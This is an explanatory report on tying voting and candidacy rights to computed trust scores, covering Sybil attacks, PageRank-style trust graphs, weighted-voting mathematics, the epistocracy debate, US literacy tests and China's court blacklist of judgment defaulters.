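# Allocating voting and governance power by computed trustworthiness scores

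## What a trust score is and how it becomes political power

A trust score is a number or label that indicates how far others can rely on a person. An organisation or a program computes it from records or from other people's judgments. Banks have used credit scores for decades, and online marketplaces show buyers a seller's rating before they pay. These scores mostly affect private dealings, but some governments, online platforms and blockchain groups have attached political power to trust scores, using them to help decide who may take part in a decision, how much each vote counts, or who may stand for office.

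Trust scores can measure quite different things. Some track honesty, meaning whether a person tells the truth and keeps promises. Others track competence at some task, work done for a group, or obedience to the law. The most minimal kind establishes only that an account belongs to one real human being, not that the person is honest or competent. A person can easily have one of these qualities without the others. An honest member may know nothing about the budget under discussion, and a hardworking contributor may stand to profit from the result. Eliza Oak, a political scientist, makes a similar point in *Designing reward systems for web3 governance*, a guide from a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies. A credit score, which reflects financial reliability, and a driving record, which reflects careful driving, can't substitute for each other.

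Even a group that knows which quality it wants has to compute the score from something it can observe. Oak imagines a community that awards one point for attending a town hall meeting and five for voting. Regular attendance might show civic commitment or just a lot of free time. Endorsements from fellow members come closer to measuring the quality of a contribution, but they take effort to collect and invite bribery.

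### Three ways a score turns into power

A gate shuts out people who fall below a threshold or whose names appear on a list. A housing cooperative uses a gate if it lets only members with a clean payment record vote at the annual meeting. Everyone who gets through may still have an equal say.

A voting weight is how much one person's vote counts. A baking contest might count a judge's marks double if her marks in earlier years agreed closely with the rest of the panel. Every judge still takes part, but some affect the result more than others.

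A score can also decide who or what reaches the ballot. A sports club might bar anyone with a poor credit score from standing for treasurer, while still letting every member vote. The powers that a16z crypto's guide suggests attaching to reputation include issuing a proposal and serving as a delegate, who votes on behalf of others. Such restrictions are easy to overlook because all votes count equally, but they limit the options members can vote for.

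### The equal-vote baseline

The baseline for judging all of these arrangements is equal voting, in which everyone has the same weight. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual votes into a single decision, the precise condition for equal voting is called anonymity. A voting rule satisfies anonymity if the result stays the same when voters swap ballots, whether or not the ballots are secret. Suppose three people vote on a motion, the first with a weight of 3 and the others with a weight of 1 each. If only the first votes yes, the motion passes by 3 to 2. If she swaps ballots with one of the others, it fails by 1 to 4, although there is still only one yes vote.

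Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, meaning that it doesn't matter who cast which vote, and three further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists these three: the rule must work for every possible combination of votes, treat the two options alike, and respond positively when voters change sides, so that a single switch breaks a tie. The theorem doesn't prove that unequal weights are wrong, but a group that adopts them gives up anonymity, and anyone who defends the weights has to justify that loss.

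The formal condition applies only to a fixed set of voters and a fixed pair of options, so a rule that meets it still satisfies it after people are excluded before the count. The inequality shows up only when the excluded people are included in the calculation with a weight of zero. Even this correction doesn't detect a bar on candidates, which requires separately checking whether everyone had the same right to stand.

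### Why an online vote cannot simply count accounts

Equal voting assumes that the organiser can tell one voter from another. This is easy at a village meeting but may be impossible on an open website, where anybody can register many accounts using different email addresses. If each account gets one vote, a person with a hundred accounts gets a hundred votes. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one person gains influence by operating many accounts that pass as different people.

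*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, showed how hard it is to tell whether two identities come from two separate sources. The paper is about computer networks, but the same difficulty applies to voters. A participant in a network sees the others only as identities that send messages. To check that two identities are separate, it can rely on a trusted agency, test them itself, or accept the word of identities it has already admitted.

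Testing means setting a task that one participant could not do twice at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant the system admits can pass such a test as ten identities. The tests must also run simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker can reuse the same machine to pass under any number of names, one after another. A phone-number check on voters has the first weakness, since a person with ten numbers can pass it ten times.

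Vouching has a similar weakness, though it looks more promising because it resembles the way people introduce friends to each other. If the system admits any newcomer with, say, five vouchers, then five colluding members can vouch for an unlimited number of invented ones. One attacker who has already got five false accounts admitted can do the same alone. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large system meets.

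That leaves certification. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification depends on a central authority that gives each participant exactly one identity, and Douceur offered no method for making sure that it does. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to fill that gap with evidence that an account belongs to a real human who holds no other account in the system.

### Trust graphs and PageRank

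Another response is to weight each account by how much other members trust it. A trust graph records this trust as a network in which each link shows that one member trusts or vouches for another. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) describes each link as a statement by one user certifying that another is trustworthy. An algorithm then converts these links into one score per member.

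The best-known algorithm for the job is PageRank, which Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, introduced to rank web pages for the search engine that became Google. It scores each member of a network by the scores of those who link to them. An endorsement from a high-scoring member is therefore worth more than one from a low-scoring member, and a member who endorses many people splits the benefit among them. With people in place of pages, and N for the number of members, the rule is:

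score of X = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over everyone who trusts X, of that person's score divided by the number of people he or she trusts)

The number d is the damping factor, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. They explained it with an imaginary surfer who clicks on links but sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. At each step, the surfer follows a link with probability 0.85 and restarts with probability 0.15. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there, so all the scores add to one.

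In a group of three, A and B trust each other, C trusts A, and nobody trusts C. Every member receives a floor of 0.15/3, or 0.05, from the random restarts. The computation can begin by giving each member a score of one third. After one round, C, with no endorsers, drops to the floor, B stays at 0.33, and A, with two endorsers, rises to 0.62. Further rounds pass score between A and B until the scores settle at about 0.49 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.05 for C.

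C's endorsement raised A's score but not its own. B has one endorser and C has none, yet B scores nine times as much as C because A and B endorse each other. A's score flows to B and back, losing 15% on each leg, so about 72% of it returns, then 72% of that, and so on. The total comes to about 3.6 times the original amount. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, report that a web page can often raise its PageRank by a factor of 3 to 4 by forming such a loop with one other page.

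The partner can be a fake account. Suppose C withdraws the link to A, opens a second account, D, and has the two accounts endorse each other. C's score rises from 0.05 to 0.25, although nobody else's opinion of C has changed, and C now controls half of the group's total score.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D (fake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B trust each other, C trusts A | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | none |
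| C drops A; C and D trust each other | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same links, but every restart lands on A | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

The usual defence, shown in the last row, is to send the restarts only to a chosen page or group of pages, often called seeds, instead of to everyone. Brin and Page noted that this can make it nearly impossible to mislead the system deliberately. Fake accounts then have no guaranteed minimum score to pool, and they gain nothing until someone connected to a seed endorses them. But an honest newcomer whom nobody has endorsed also gets nothing, and whoever picks the seeds has a great deal of influence over everybody's score.

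Some choice of this kind is hard to avoid. Cheng and Friedman, whose result Hopcroft and Sheldon discuss, proved that no symmetric scoring rule can fully resist Sybil attacks. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the members only relabels the scores. Their standard is strict because it requires that nobody can improve their ranking at all by adding fake accounts, and systems can limit the damage without meeting it. Still, a designer who wants strong protection against fake accounts has to treat some people as special from the start, and so give up a symmetry that closely resembles the anonymity condition for votes.

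The damping factor is a choice too. Boldi, Santini and Vigna call it "eminently empirical" in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, and most users keep the original 0.85. With a value of 0.5, the three members in the first row would score 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17, and C would look far less marginal on the same evidence.

The effect of a trust score depends on the power attached to it. If the group uses the first row as voting weights and decides by majority, the outcome is always the same as under equal voting, because any two of the three members hold more than half the weight. If the group instead sets a minimum score of 0.10, C is excluded. The weights start to change outcomes as the group grows. If two more newcomers join who also trust A and whom nobody trusts, A and B together hold 0.91 of the weight, so the two insiders always outvote the three newcomers.

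### False exclusion and entrenchment

Two harms recur wherever scores determine power. One is false exclusion, which means shutting out or down-weighting someone who should have counted fully. C's score of 0.05 doesn't show whether C is a fraud or someone who joined last week. The harm can be large even when a gate seems accurate. If an online vote has 10,000 real people and 500 fake accounts, a gate that stops 90% of the fakes and 3% of the people blocks 450 fakes and 300 people. Two in every five accounts it blocks belong to people who had a right to vote. These errors also affect some groups more than others. A check that relies on a mobile phone or a credit card excludes people who have neither, and they are likely to want different things from the other voters. An operator who reports only how many fakes the gate blocked leaves out how many real people it blocked, which readers need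 to know to judge the gate.

Entrenchment occurs when members who already have high scores decide who gets high scores next. In a trust graph this happens without anyone intending it, because the endorsements that count most come from members who already rank high. It can also be built into the design. a16z crypto's guide acknowledges that reputation systems may favour early members, who start accumulating reputation sooner. It also quotes a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that a community might begin with 10 to 100 hand-picked contributors and then let the participants in each round set the entry criteria for the next. Buterin offered this as a route to decentralisation, and it may work if the early members choose criteria that let others in. But the procedure doesn't require this, and the people they exclude have no vote on the criteria.

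The report first covers the argument for giving better voters more votes, then China's blacklists and village points, and schemes for proving that each voter is one person. It next covers trials of quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on one question uses n squared credits, and blockchain organisations that allocate votes by money or earned reputation, including the Stellar Community Fund. It then covers X's Community Notes, the recommendation project Tournesol, votes on how chatbots behave, votes cast by AI agents, and the limits set by election law and the EU's ban on social scoring.

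## The argument for giving better voters more votes, and the objections

The main argument for abandoning equal voting is that some people understand public affairs better than others, so counting all opinions equally wastes what the better-informed know. John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, proposed a voting scheme based on this argument in 1861. The modern form of the idea is called epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

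### Mill's plural voting

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and educated people to have more than one. He expected manual labourers to be the majority of voters in most countries, and he feared that they would know too little about politics and would pass laws in the interest of their own class. He meant the extra votes to counter both dangers.

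Mill thought nobody could reliably judge which of two individuals was wiser, but he believed large groups could be roughly compared. Since England had no national system of examinations, he suggested using occupation. Employers, bankers and merchants might receive two or more votes after doing the work successfully for about three years, a delay that would stop people from taking a post in name only. University graduates and members of the professions could qualify too. He rejected wealth as a test, except as a stopgap, because getting rich depends so much on luck. Anyone, however poor, could also earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination.

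Mill also held that the privileged voters must never be able to outvote the rest of the community put together, because they could then pass class legislation of their own. He gave no figures, but if a tenth of the voters had extra votes, they would need nine votes each to match everyone else combined.

Mill thought it was an insult to deny people any say, but not to give them a smaller say than others. He would still have refused the vote to anyone who couldn't read, write and do basic arithmetic, and to anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years.

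In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund opposes Mill's plan but treats it as the hardest version of the argument to answer. Aristotle had objected to Plato's rule by a wise few, arguing that even the wisest people decide better together with others. Mill's plan allows for this by including everyone in the discussion and the vote, while still giving more weight to those who are likely to judge well.

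### Brennan's epistocracy

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, revived the argument in his book *Against Democracy* (2016). He starts with a criminal trial, an example he had already used in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). If the jurors ignore the evidence, rely on conspiracy theories, or convict the defendant for being a Muslim, he argues, enforcing their verdict would be unjust even if it happened to be correct. From this he derives a "competence principle", under which nobody should lose life, liberty or property by force because of a decision that incompetent people made, or that competent people made incompetently. He applies the principle to voters because elections also impose high-stakes decisions on people who never agreed to them.

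His claims about results are more cautious. Brennan's *Return of the Philosopher King?*, an excerpt from a draft of the book, concedes that there isn't yet enough evidence to prefer epistocracy outright. He argues that some workable form would probably outperform democracy, and that if one did, we ought to adopt it. He describes five forms:

| Form | How it works | Where competence enters |
|---|---|---|
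| Restricted suffrage | Only people who show competence may vote or stand for office | Gate |
| Plural voting | Everyone has a vote, and more competent people have extra ones | Voting weight |
| Enfranchisement lottery | A random draw picks thousands of people, who may vote after completing exercises that build competence | Training before the vote |
| Epistocratic veto | A democratic body passes laws, and a body with restricted membership can block them | Gate on the blocking body |
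| Simulated oracle | Everyone votes and takes a political knowledge quiz, and the count adjusts for the scores | Voting weight, or a statistical estimate |

Lopez Guerra (2021) defends the lottery as a permissible alternative to universal suffrage and doubts that competence tests or the simulated oracle would do better.

The simulated oracle relies most on computation. In the version Brennan describes in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), the government collects votes, quiz answers and demographic details. It then estimates how knowledge changes the votes of otherwise similar people, and calculates what the whole public would have chosen if fully informed. Publishing the raw data would let newspapers and political scientists check the calculation. They could still disagree about which quiz questions to use and which characteristics to hold constant, and in a close vote those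 choices could decide the winner.

### The best weights for unequal voters

Mathematicians have worked out how much extra weight a better voter should get in one simple case. The vote is between two options, one of them correct, and neither is more likely to be correct in advance. Voters make their mistakes independently, so one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. If p is a voter's chance of being right, the weights that give the group its best chance of being right are:

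weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in 1982. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) explored what it means for groups. The reasoning treats each vote as evidence. A voter who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to back an option if it is correct as if it is wrong (0.9 / 0.1). For a voter who is right 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5. If the votes are independent, their ratios multiply, so two 60% voters on the same side count for 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, still much less than nine. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the votes can be added with weights of 2.20 for the 90% voter and 0.41 for each 60% voter.

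With these weights, the 90% voter outvotes the other two together, and the group is right 90% of the time. Under equal voting, it is right whenever at least two of the three are:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- the better voter and exactly one other are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
- only the two weaker voters are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The total is 79.2%, so weighting adds almost 11 percentage points. But suppose the score is wrong and the supposed expert is right only 60% of the time. The expert still decides every vote, so the group is also right 60% of the time, while equal voting among three such people would be right 64.8% of the time. Those weights beat equal votes only if the expert's true accuracy exceeds about 69%. That leaves room for some error in the score, but a group that never checks it will repeat the same mistake at every vote.

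The weights don't always make one person a dictator. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three other voters who are each right 60% of the time. The two experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The group is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% under equal voting and 90% if one expert decides alone.

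The formula is most sensitive where competence is hardest to measure. In *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain*, Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras (2019) point out that raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 more than doubles the weight, from about 2.2 to 4.6. Yet a voter at 0.9 has a 35% chance of answering ten test questions perfectly. Estimating p from that record alone would give a value of 1 and an infinite weight. Leonardos and colleagues therefore cap the score just below 1. A voter at 0.5 gets no weight, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight, meaning the vote should count for the opposite side. Leonardos and colleagues suspend such participants instead.

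Someone also has to estimate each voter's p. Shapley and Grofman suggest using a record of past predictions or, where none exists, having voters rate one another. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) describes a third method, which is to measure how often each person agrees with the majority. This works when the majority is usually right, but when most people share a misconception, it gives lower scores to those who have avoided it.

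Even with perfect scores, the benefit of weighting votes shrinks as a group grows. According to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, if independent voters are each right more than half the time, a larger group's majority vote is more likely to be correct, and its accuracy approaches certainty. Grofman and colleagues note that a majority of thirteen voters who are each right 80% of the time will be right more than 99% of the time. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the figure is about 98%. So the formula gives a good reason to weight votes on a small expert committee but almost none to do so in a national election, unless the average voter does no better than chance or voters tend to make the same errors. Brennan's case for weighting votes in a large electorate needs something like one of these conditions to hold, and he cites research by the economist Bryan Caplan and the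 political scientist Scott Althaus that, if correct, would mean that voters do worse than chance.

### Shared errors and conflicting interests

Voters often make the same errors because they read the same news, attend the same universities and trust the same experts. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time but always vote the same way, while four others are independently right 60% of the time. The formula gives the first three enough weight to win every vote, so the group is right 70% of the time. Equal voting is right 72.1% of the time, because the other four can overrule the trio when they all disagree with it. The formula does worse even though the scores are perfectly accurate, because it treats the trio's shared opinion as three independent ones.

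| Group | Equal votes | Formula weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 79.2% | 90% |
| The same weights, but the expert is really at 0.6 | 64.8% | 60% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| Three at 0.7 who always agree, four independent at 0.6 | 72.1% | 70% |

Shapley and Grofman's remedy is to treat each bloc as a single voter and give it one weight, which requires knowing who belongs to which bloc. Correlation can cause a large loss of information. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports that, when experts give numerical estimates, J experts with correlation ρ between them are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred experts are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. An exam that selects people with similar schooling may therefore raise the average voter's knowledge while reducing the number of independent opinions.

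The other premise is that a correct answer exists. According to *Are Two Better Than One*, the jury theorem supports wide participation "when all voters share the same objective". The formula for weights depends on the same condition. Suppose a town has to choose between a bus route and a car park. Drivers and non-drivers may agree on every fact about cost and use and still want different things. Neither group is wrong, so there is no p to put into the formula, and giving drivers extra votes only makes the car park more likely to win.

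Shapley and Grofman propose that, where there may be no correct choice, "correct" could mean whatever a majority of an infinitely large population would choose. The mathematics still works under this definition, but it no longer supports epistocracy, because an equal vote now determines what is correct, and the voters who earn extra weight are those who best predict its result.

Most political questions mix facts with interests. A budget vote depends partly on what a programme will achieve, which experts can help to judge, and partly on who should pay for it. Giving someone's whole ballot more weight increases their influence over both. Mill capped the educated vote because he saw that the educated could use it to favour themselves, but a cap only limits how far they can do so.

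### Estlund's objections and Brennan's replies

Estlund accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some citizens know more of the better ones, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. As Brennan reports the objection, we can always ask an expert, "You may know better, but who made you boss?" A dietitian may know what her relatives should eat, but she has no right to make them eat it.

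Brennan agrees that experts have no right to rule, but says he needs only the claim that incompetent people have no right to rule over others either, and that taking power away from them protects everyone else. This justifies taking power from the juror who ignores the evidence. It is less convincing as a defence of a voting system, because the people who pass the test still make laws for those who fail it, and those who fail can still ask what gives the others the right to rule them. It also fits Mill's scheme badly, because a competent labourer with one vote has done nothing to justify having less power than a banker with two.

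Estlund's next objection starts from the premise that political power needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which means roughly that no reasonable person could reject it. He doesn't define exactly who counts as qualified. He grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself better, other things being equal. But people can reasonably accept that and still deny that the educated people in their own society should have more votes than the rest.

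Brennan gives two good examples that support his opponent. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates may vote well by following her well-informed sister, but she would fail an exam. A test that includes economics would exclude people who reasonably think that civil liberties matter far more in this election. Brennan concedes, for the sake of argument, that a voter exam fails Estlund's requirement, but he replies that universal suffrage is worse. He argues that an exam would be about as unjust as a minimum voting age, which also draws a line that reasonable people can dispute and which we regard as at most a minor injustice. Universal suffrage, he argues, is more like a policy of enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

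The voting-age comparison exposes a weakness, and Estlund admits in a footnote that excluding children is a challenge for his argument. But nearly everyone reaches 18 without effort or an official's approval. An exam could exclude some adults for life, even if, as Brennan says, they remain free to study and try again. The jury comparison is weaker still. The bad jurors in Brennan's example admit to ignoring the evidence, or there is strong proof that they did. A low exam score shows that a person lacks certain facts, which is much poorer evidence of how that person decided to vote. Brennan's argument assumes that the exam picks out the right people, which his opponents doubt.

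Estlund's demographic objection in *Why Not Epistocracy?* gives a reason for the doubt. He argues that educated people may be more likely to have other traits that damage their judgment enough to cancel the benefit of their education. If most graduates are white and wealthy, for example, extra votes for graduates also increase the effect of whatever those groups tend to overlook. A state could correct for this by choosing a sample of graduates that matches the population by race, class and gender. Estlund answers that the sample might still contain too many people with a bias that no survey can measure or that nobody has thought of. He considers this worry reasonable enough to defeat the scheme, even if it can't be proved.

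That makes it very easy to object, since somebody can suspect a hidden bias in almost any group. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, give the point a stronger basis by comparing it to a familiar error in medicine. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to patients at high risk. Similarly, political knowledge may improve everyone's judgment, yet the people who acquire it may still judge worse than others for separate reasons.

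Suppose learning about politics raises anyone's chance of voting correctly by 10 percentage points. Half the population belongs to affluent social circles that share a mistaken belief, so its members start at 40%, while everyone else starts at 60%. If 80% of the affluent half and 20% of the other half pass the exam, those who pass vote correctly 54% of the time and those who fail 56%. Even though the exam measures knowledge accurately and knowledge helps everybody, restricting the vote to those who pass lowers the average voter's chance of voting correctly from 55% to 54%.

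Real figures might give the opposite result. Ingham and Wiens conclude only that epistocrats have given no reason to expect their average voter to do better, since nobody has a direct measure of who votes correctly. Estlund says that claims about competence can't justify equal voting either. Defenders of equal votes therefore need a different argument, such as fairness or equal respect. But fairness alone may not be enough. Estlund argues that tossing a coin would be just as fair in principle, and Brennan adds that it would be fairer in practice, because a coin is harder to manipulate or corrupt. However, a coin toss treats everyone alike only by ignoring all their views, whereas under majority rule one person's change of mind can break a tie, which is the responsiveness condition in May's theorem.

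In reply to the demographic objection, Brennan argues that democracies have the same problem. Wealthier people, ethnic majorities and the middle-aged vote at higher rates, even in countries where voting is compulsory. He ranks eight systems by how much extra influence each gives to advantaged groups. The simulated oracle ranks best, followed by the enfranchisement lottery, universal suffrage with compulsory voting, and universal suffrage with voluntary voting.

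This argument works against anyone who thinks an unrepresentative electorate is enough to condemn a system. But plural voting comes seventh in his ranking and restricted suffrage last, so the two forms that most directly turn a competence score into power do worse on this measure than ordinary democracy. The simulated oracle's first place also depends on correcting for the right characteristics, and it can't correct for the ones that Estlund says nobody has measured.

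Brennan has another answer for cases where an exam mostly excludes disadvantaged groups. He says we don't call it unjust to require surgeons to have medical degrees, even when past oppression has kept some groups out of medical school, because the injustice lies in the oppression. But voters, unlike surgeons, decide who gets a good education. Mill himself observed that rulers have to consider the interests of people with votes and may ignore everyone else. If a badly funded school leaves its pupils unable to pass the exam, they also lose the votes they might have used to improve the school, which is a clear case of entrenchment.

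Landa and Pevnick (2019) question whether we have to choose between democracy and epistocracy. They argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already puts competent people in power, through mechanisms that avoid both the demographic objection and the objection from reasonable disagreement. If they are right, a country can seek competence in its representatives without ranking its voters.

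### Literacy tests in the American South

Southern states began requiring voters to pass literacy and "understanding" tests in the 1890s. Applicants often had to interpret a passage of the state constitution, and the local registrar chose the passage and judged the answer.

In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the US Supreme Court described how registrars applied literacy tests unequally. They often excused white applicants or gave them easy versions and help with the answers, but typically made Black applicants pass difficult versions without help or a single mistake. In Forrest County, Mississippi, a registrar rejected six Black applicants who had university degrees. By 1964, only 6.4% of voting-age Black people in Mississippi were registered, and the white rate was at least about 50 percentage points higher. Poll taxes and violence also kept people away, so the tests don't account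 for the whole gap.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests in the places it covered, mostly in the South. *Epistocracy as an alternative to democracy* (2017), a review of Brennan's book, points out that Congress didn't ban them permanently until 1975.

Mill had foreseen the problem a century earlier. Under the literacy test he proposed, applicants would copy a sentence and do a simple sum, in public and under fixed rules. He would have liked to test history and geography as well, but thought this would lead to "partiality, chicanery, and every kind of fraud". He wrote that it was better to give the vote to everyone or refuse it to everyone than to let an official decide who should have it.

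In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) uses literacy tests to defend his claim that even a suspected but unproven bias can count against a competence test. He imagines a literacy test with no detectable racial effect and suggests that we would still be right to object to it, though he admits that his argument "runs out at this point". The history of real literacy tests supports a simpler objection, which doesn't depend on hidden biases among the people who pass. The officials who ran them wanted a particular result and used the tests as a respectable way to get it.

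Brennan accepts that governments could use exams to disenfranchise their opponents, and that a badly run exam could produce worse results than universal suffrage. He hopes that public anger about disenfranchisement would keep officials honest, and suggests a trial in a relatively uncorrupt state such as New Hampshire. In the South, though, the people with most reason to be angry couldn't vote against the politicians responsible, and only federal law ended the practice. A standard set of questions marked by computer would have removed the registrar's discretion over each applicant, but the same state governments would still have written the questions, set the pass mark and run the segregated schools that prepared people for the test.

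## China's blacklists and village points

China has no single national score for its citizens, although people outside the country often assume it does. Its social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, local points schemes and company ratings. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from a German institute that studies China, traces some of the confusion to Sesame Credit, the technology company Alibaba's commercial trust rating, which isn't part of the official system. Forty-seven institutions shape the official system without a clear shared definition of "credit". *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, attributes the system's variety to competing interests within the bureaucracy and interactions between central and local governments. In March 2025 the central Party and government offices called for a more complete system covering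 government bodies, companies, social organisations and individuals, but they didn't introduce a national score for citizens.

The system mainly targets companies. Regulators rate them by sector and region, often using different methods for the same subject. Individuals enter it mostly through unpaid debts. In the government's 28 model cities, MERICS found just over 700,000 people and companies on blacklists, equal to about 0.5% of the population. Between 70% and 90% of the listings were for defying court judgments. Any effect on political participation therefore depends mainly on one list controlled by the courts.

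### The list of judgment defaulters

Chinese courts have long had trouble making people obey civil judgments. A lender might win a case and still receive nothing because the borrower has moved the money to a relative or refuses to pay. In October 2013 the courts introduced a public national list of such people, called judgment defaulters.

An unpaid debt isn't enough to put someone on the list. Under the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于公布失信被执行人名单信息的若干规定* (2017), which sets the rules for it, the court must also find at least one of six things:

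- the debtor is able to comply with the judgment but refuses
- the debtor has obstructed enforcement, for example with forged evidence, violence or threats
- the debtor has evaded enforcement through sham lawsuits or by hiding or transferring property
- the debtor has broken the rules on reporting property to the court
- the debtor has broken an order limiting luxury spending
- the debtor has refused, without good reason, to carry out a settlement

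Only the first ground explicitly requires the debtor to be able to pay. A person with no money can still be listed for failing to declare property or for taking a flight in breach of a spending order.

The court first warns the debtor of the risk in its enforcement notice. A creditor can then apply to have the debtor listed, and the court must decide within 15 days. The court can also list a debtor on its own initiative. The court's written decision gives reasons and takes effect the same day. The rules don't require a hearing beforehand. The public entry gives the person's name, sex, age and identity number, along with what the judgment required and how the person defied it. Courts can't list minors.

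How long a debtor stays on the list depends on the ground for listing. A listing for refusing to pay has no fixed term. The court must delete it within three working days after the debtor pays or carries out a settlement. The same deadline applies if the court has suspended its efforts to collect, at least two later searches have found no assets, and nobody has supplied a useful lead. Listings on the other five grounds last two years, and the court can add one to three years if the debtor used serious violence or threats, or committed several kinds of misconduct. Payment doesn't automatically end these fixed terms, so a debtor who hid assets and then paid in full six months after being listed could remain on the list for another 18 months unless the court chose to delete the entry early.

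Anyone who thinks a listing is wrong can ask the court that made it for a correction. The court has 15 days to review the request and, if it agrees, three working days to correct the entry. If it refuses, the person has 10 days to apply to the next higher court, which has another 15 days to decide. The listing stays in force throughout, so someone listed by mistake could spend about 40 days on the list after first requesting a correction.

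The government's main argument for the list is that it makes people obey the courts. *严格区分失信、失能被执行人 最高法发布典型案例*, Zhang's July 2025 report for the state broadcaster CCTV, cites the Supreme People's Court's figure of 17.1 million instances between October 2013 and June 2025 in which debtors complied or settled under pressure from the list and the spending limits. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have paid under ordinary enforcement, such as seizing a bank account. It also combines the effects of all the penalties, so it can't show whether restrictions on political office persuade anybody to pay.

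### Restrictions on standing for office

Those restrictions date from September 2016, when the central Party and government offices issued a set of Opinions, a kind of policy document, on punishing judgment defaulters. Xinhua's *最大限度惩戒“老赖”*, a report by the state news agency, counted 37 measures in 11 groups. Many concerned spending, such as limits on air travel, expensive hotels and private schools for the defaulter's children. Under one of the others, organisations no longer put listed individuals forward as candidates for three kinds of body:

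- Party congresses, whose delegates meet to choose the Communist Party's leading bodies
- people's congresses, which are the legislatures at each level of government
- political consultative conferences, which advise the government

The rule applies to candidates whom organisations recommend. Chinese electoral law also allows ten or more voters to jointly nominate a candidate for a local people's congress, and the 2016 wording doesn't mention that route, so on paper a listed person can still stand. But in a one-party state, losing the support of the Party and its affiliated organisations may well end a candidacy.

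The Opinions did not remove or reduce the right to vote of people on the debt list. The National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国选举法* (2004), an earlier version of the electoral law, gives every citizen aged 18 or over one vote per election and the right to stand, except those deprived of political rights as a criminal penalty. However, voters directly elect only the people's congresses of counties, townships and similar districts, and each higher congress is elected by the one below it. Control over who becomes a deputy at the lowest level therefore affects who can choose deputies at higher levels.

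A listing can also affect a political career before any election. The Opinions made obedience to court judgments an important consideration when someone applies to join the Party or to become a full member after probation. They also restricted the recruitment of listed people as civil servants and made a listing a factor in decisions about promoting officials. A sitting deputy who is listed doesn't automatically lose the seat. Under the 2017 court rules, the court reports the listing to the deputy's workplace and the relevant departments, which decide what to do.

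The Opinions required agencies to build the list into their own approval systems, so that software would compare names, block applications and apply penalties largely automatically. In practice, agencies often didn't receive the data. MERICS reported that only 10% to 25% of the records on various agency blacklists reached the central databases, and that even the best-standardised databases were less than 90% complete. Two people with the same record could therefore face different treatment depending on which office checked it.

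In 2025 the government issued a new edition of a catalogue meant to stop agencies from inventing their own penalties. China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, prepared it with the central bank and other departments. *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）* (2025) describes 14 types of measure. It bars people who default on court judgments from recruitment as civil servants or as staff of state-owned companies and public institutions, and restricts them from heading a public institution or a social organisation. The catalogue has no entry on voting or on candidacy for a people's congress.

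That omission doesn't cancel the 2016 restriction. The catalogue lets public bodies go beyond its 14 types where a law, a regulation or a central policy document provides for it. The 2016 Opinions are such a document, and the catalogue cites them as authority for the civil service ban. The catalogue is valid for two years from 14 March 2025, according to the NDRC notice that brought it into force, *关于印发《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》和《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的通知* (2025).

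### Village elections

Blacklists have had a more direct effect in some villages, where residents elect a committee to manage local affairs. The Chongqing Civil Affairs Bureau's *重庆市村民委员会选举规程（试行）* (2020), a trial procedure for a large municipality in south-west China, barred anyone under "joint punishment" for untrustworthiness from standing for a village committee. Under joint punishment, several agencies penalise a person whom one of them or a court has blacklisted, so the bar could reach people who had never defied a court judgment. Voters could write in someone who wasn't a candidate, but a write-in winner also had to pass an eligibility check. The procedure didn't restrict voting by blacklisted people.

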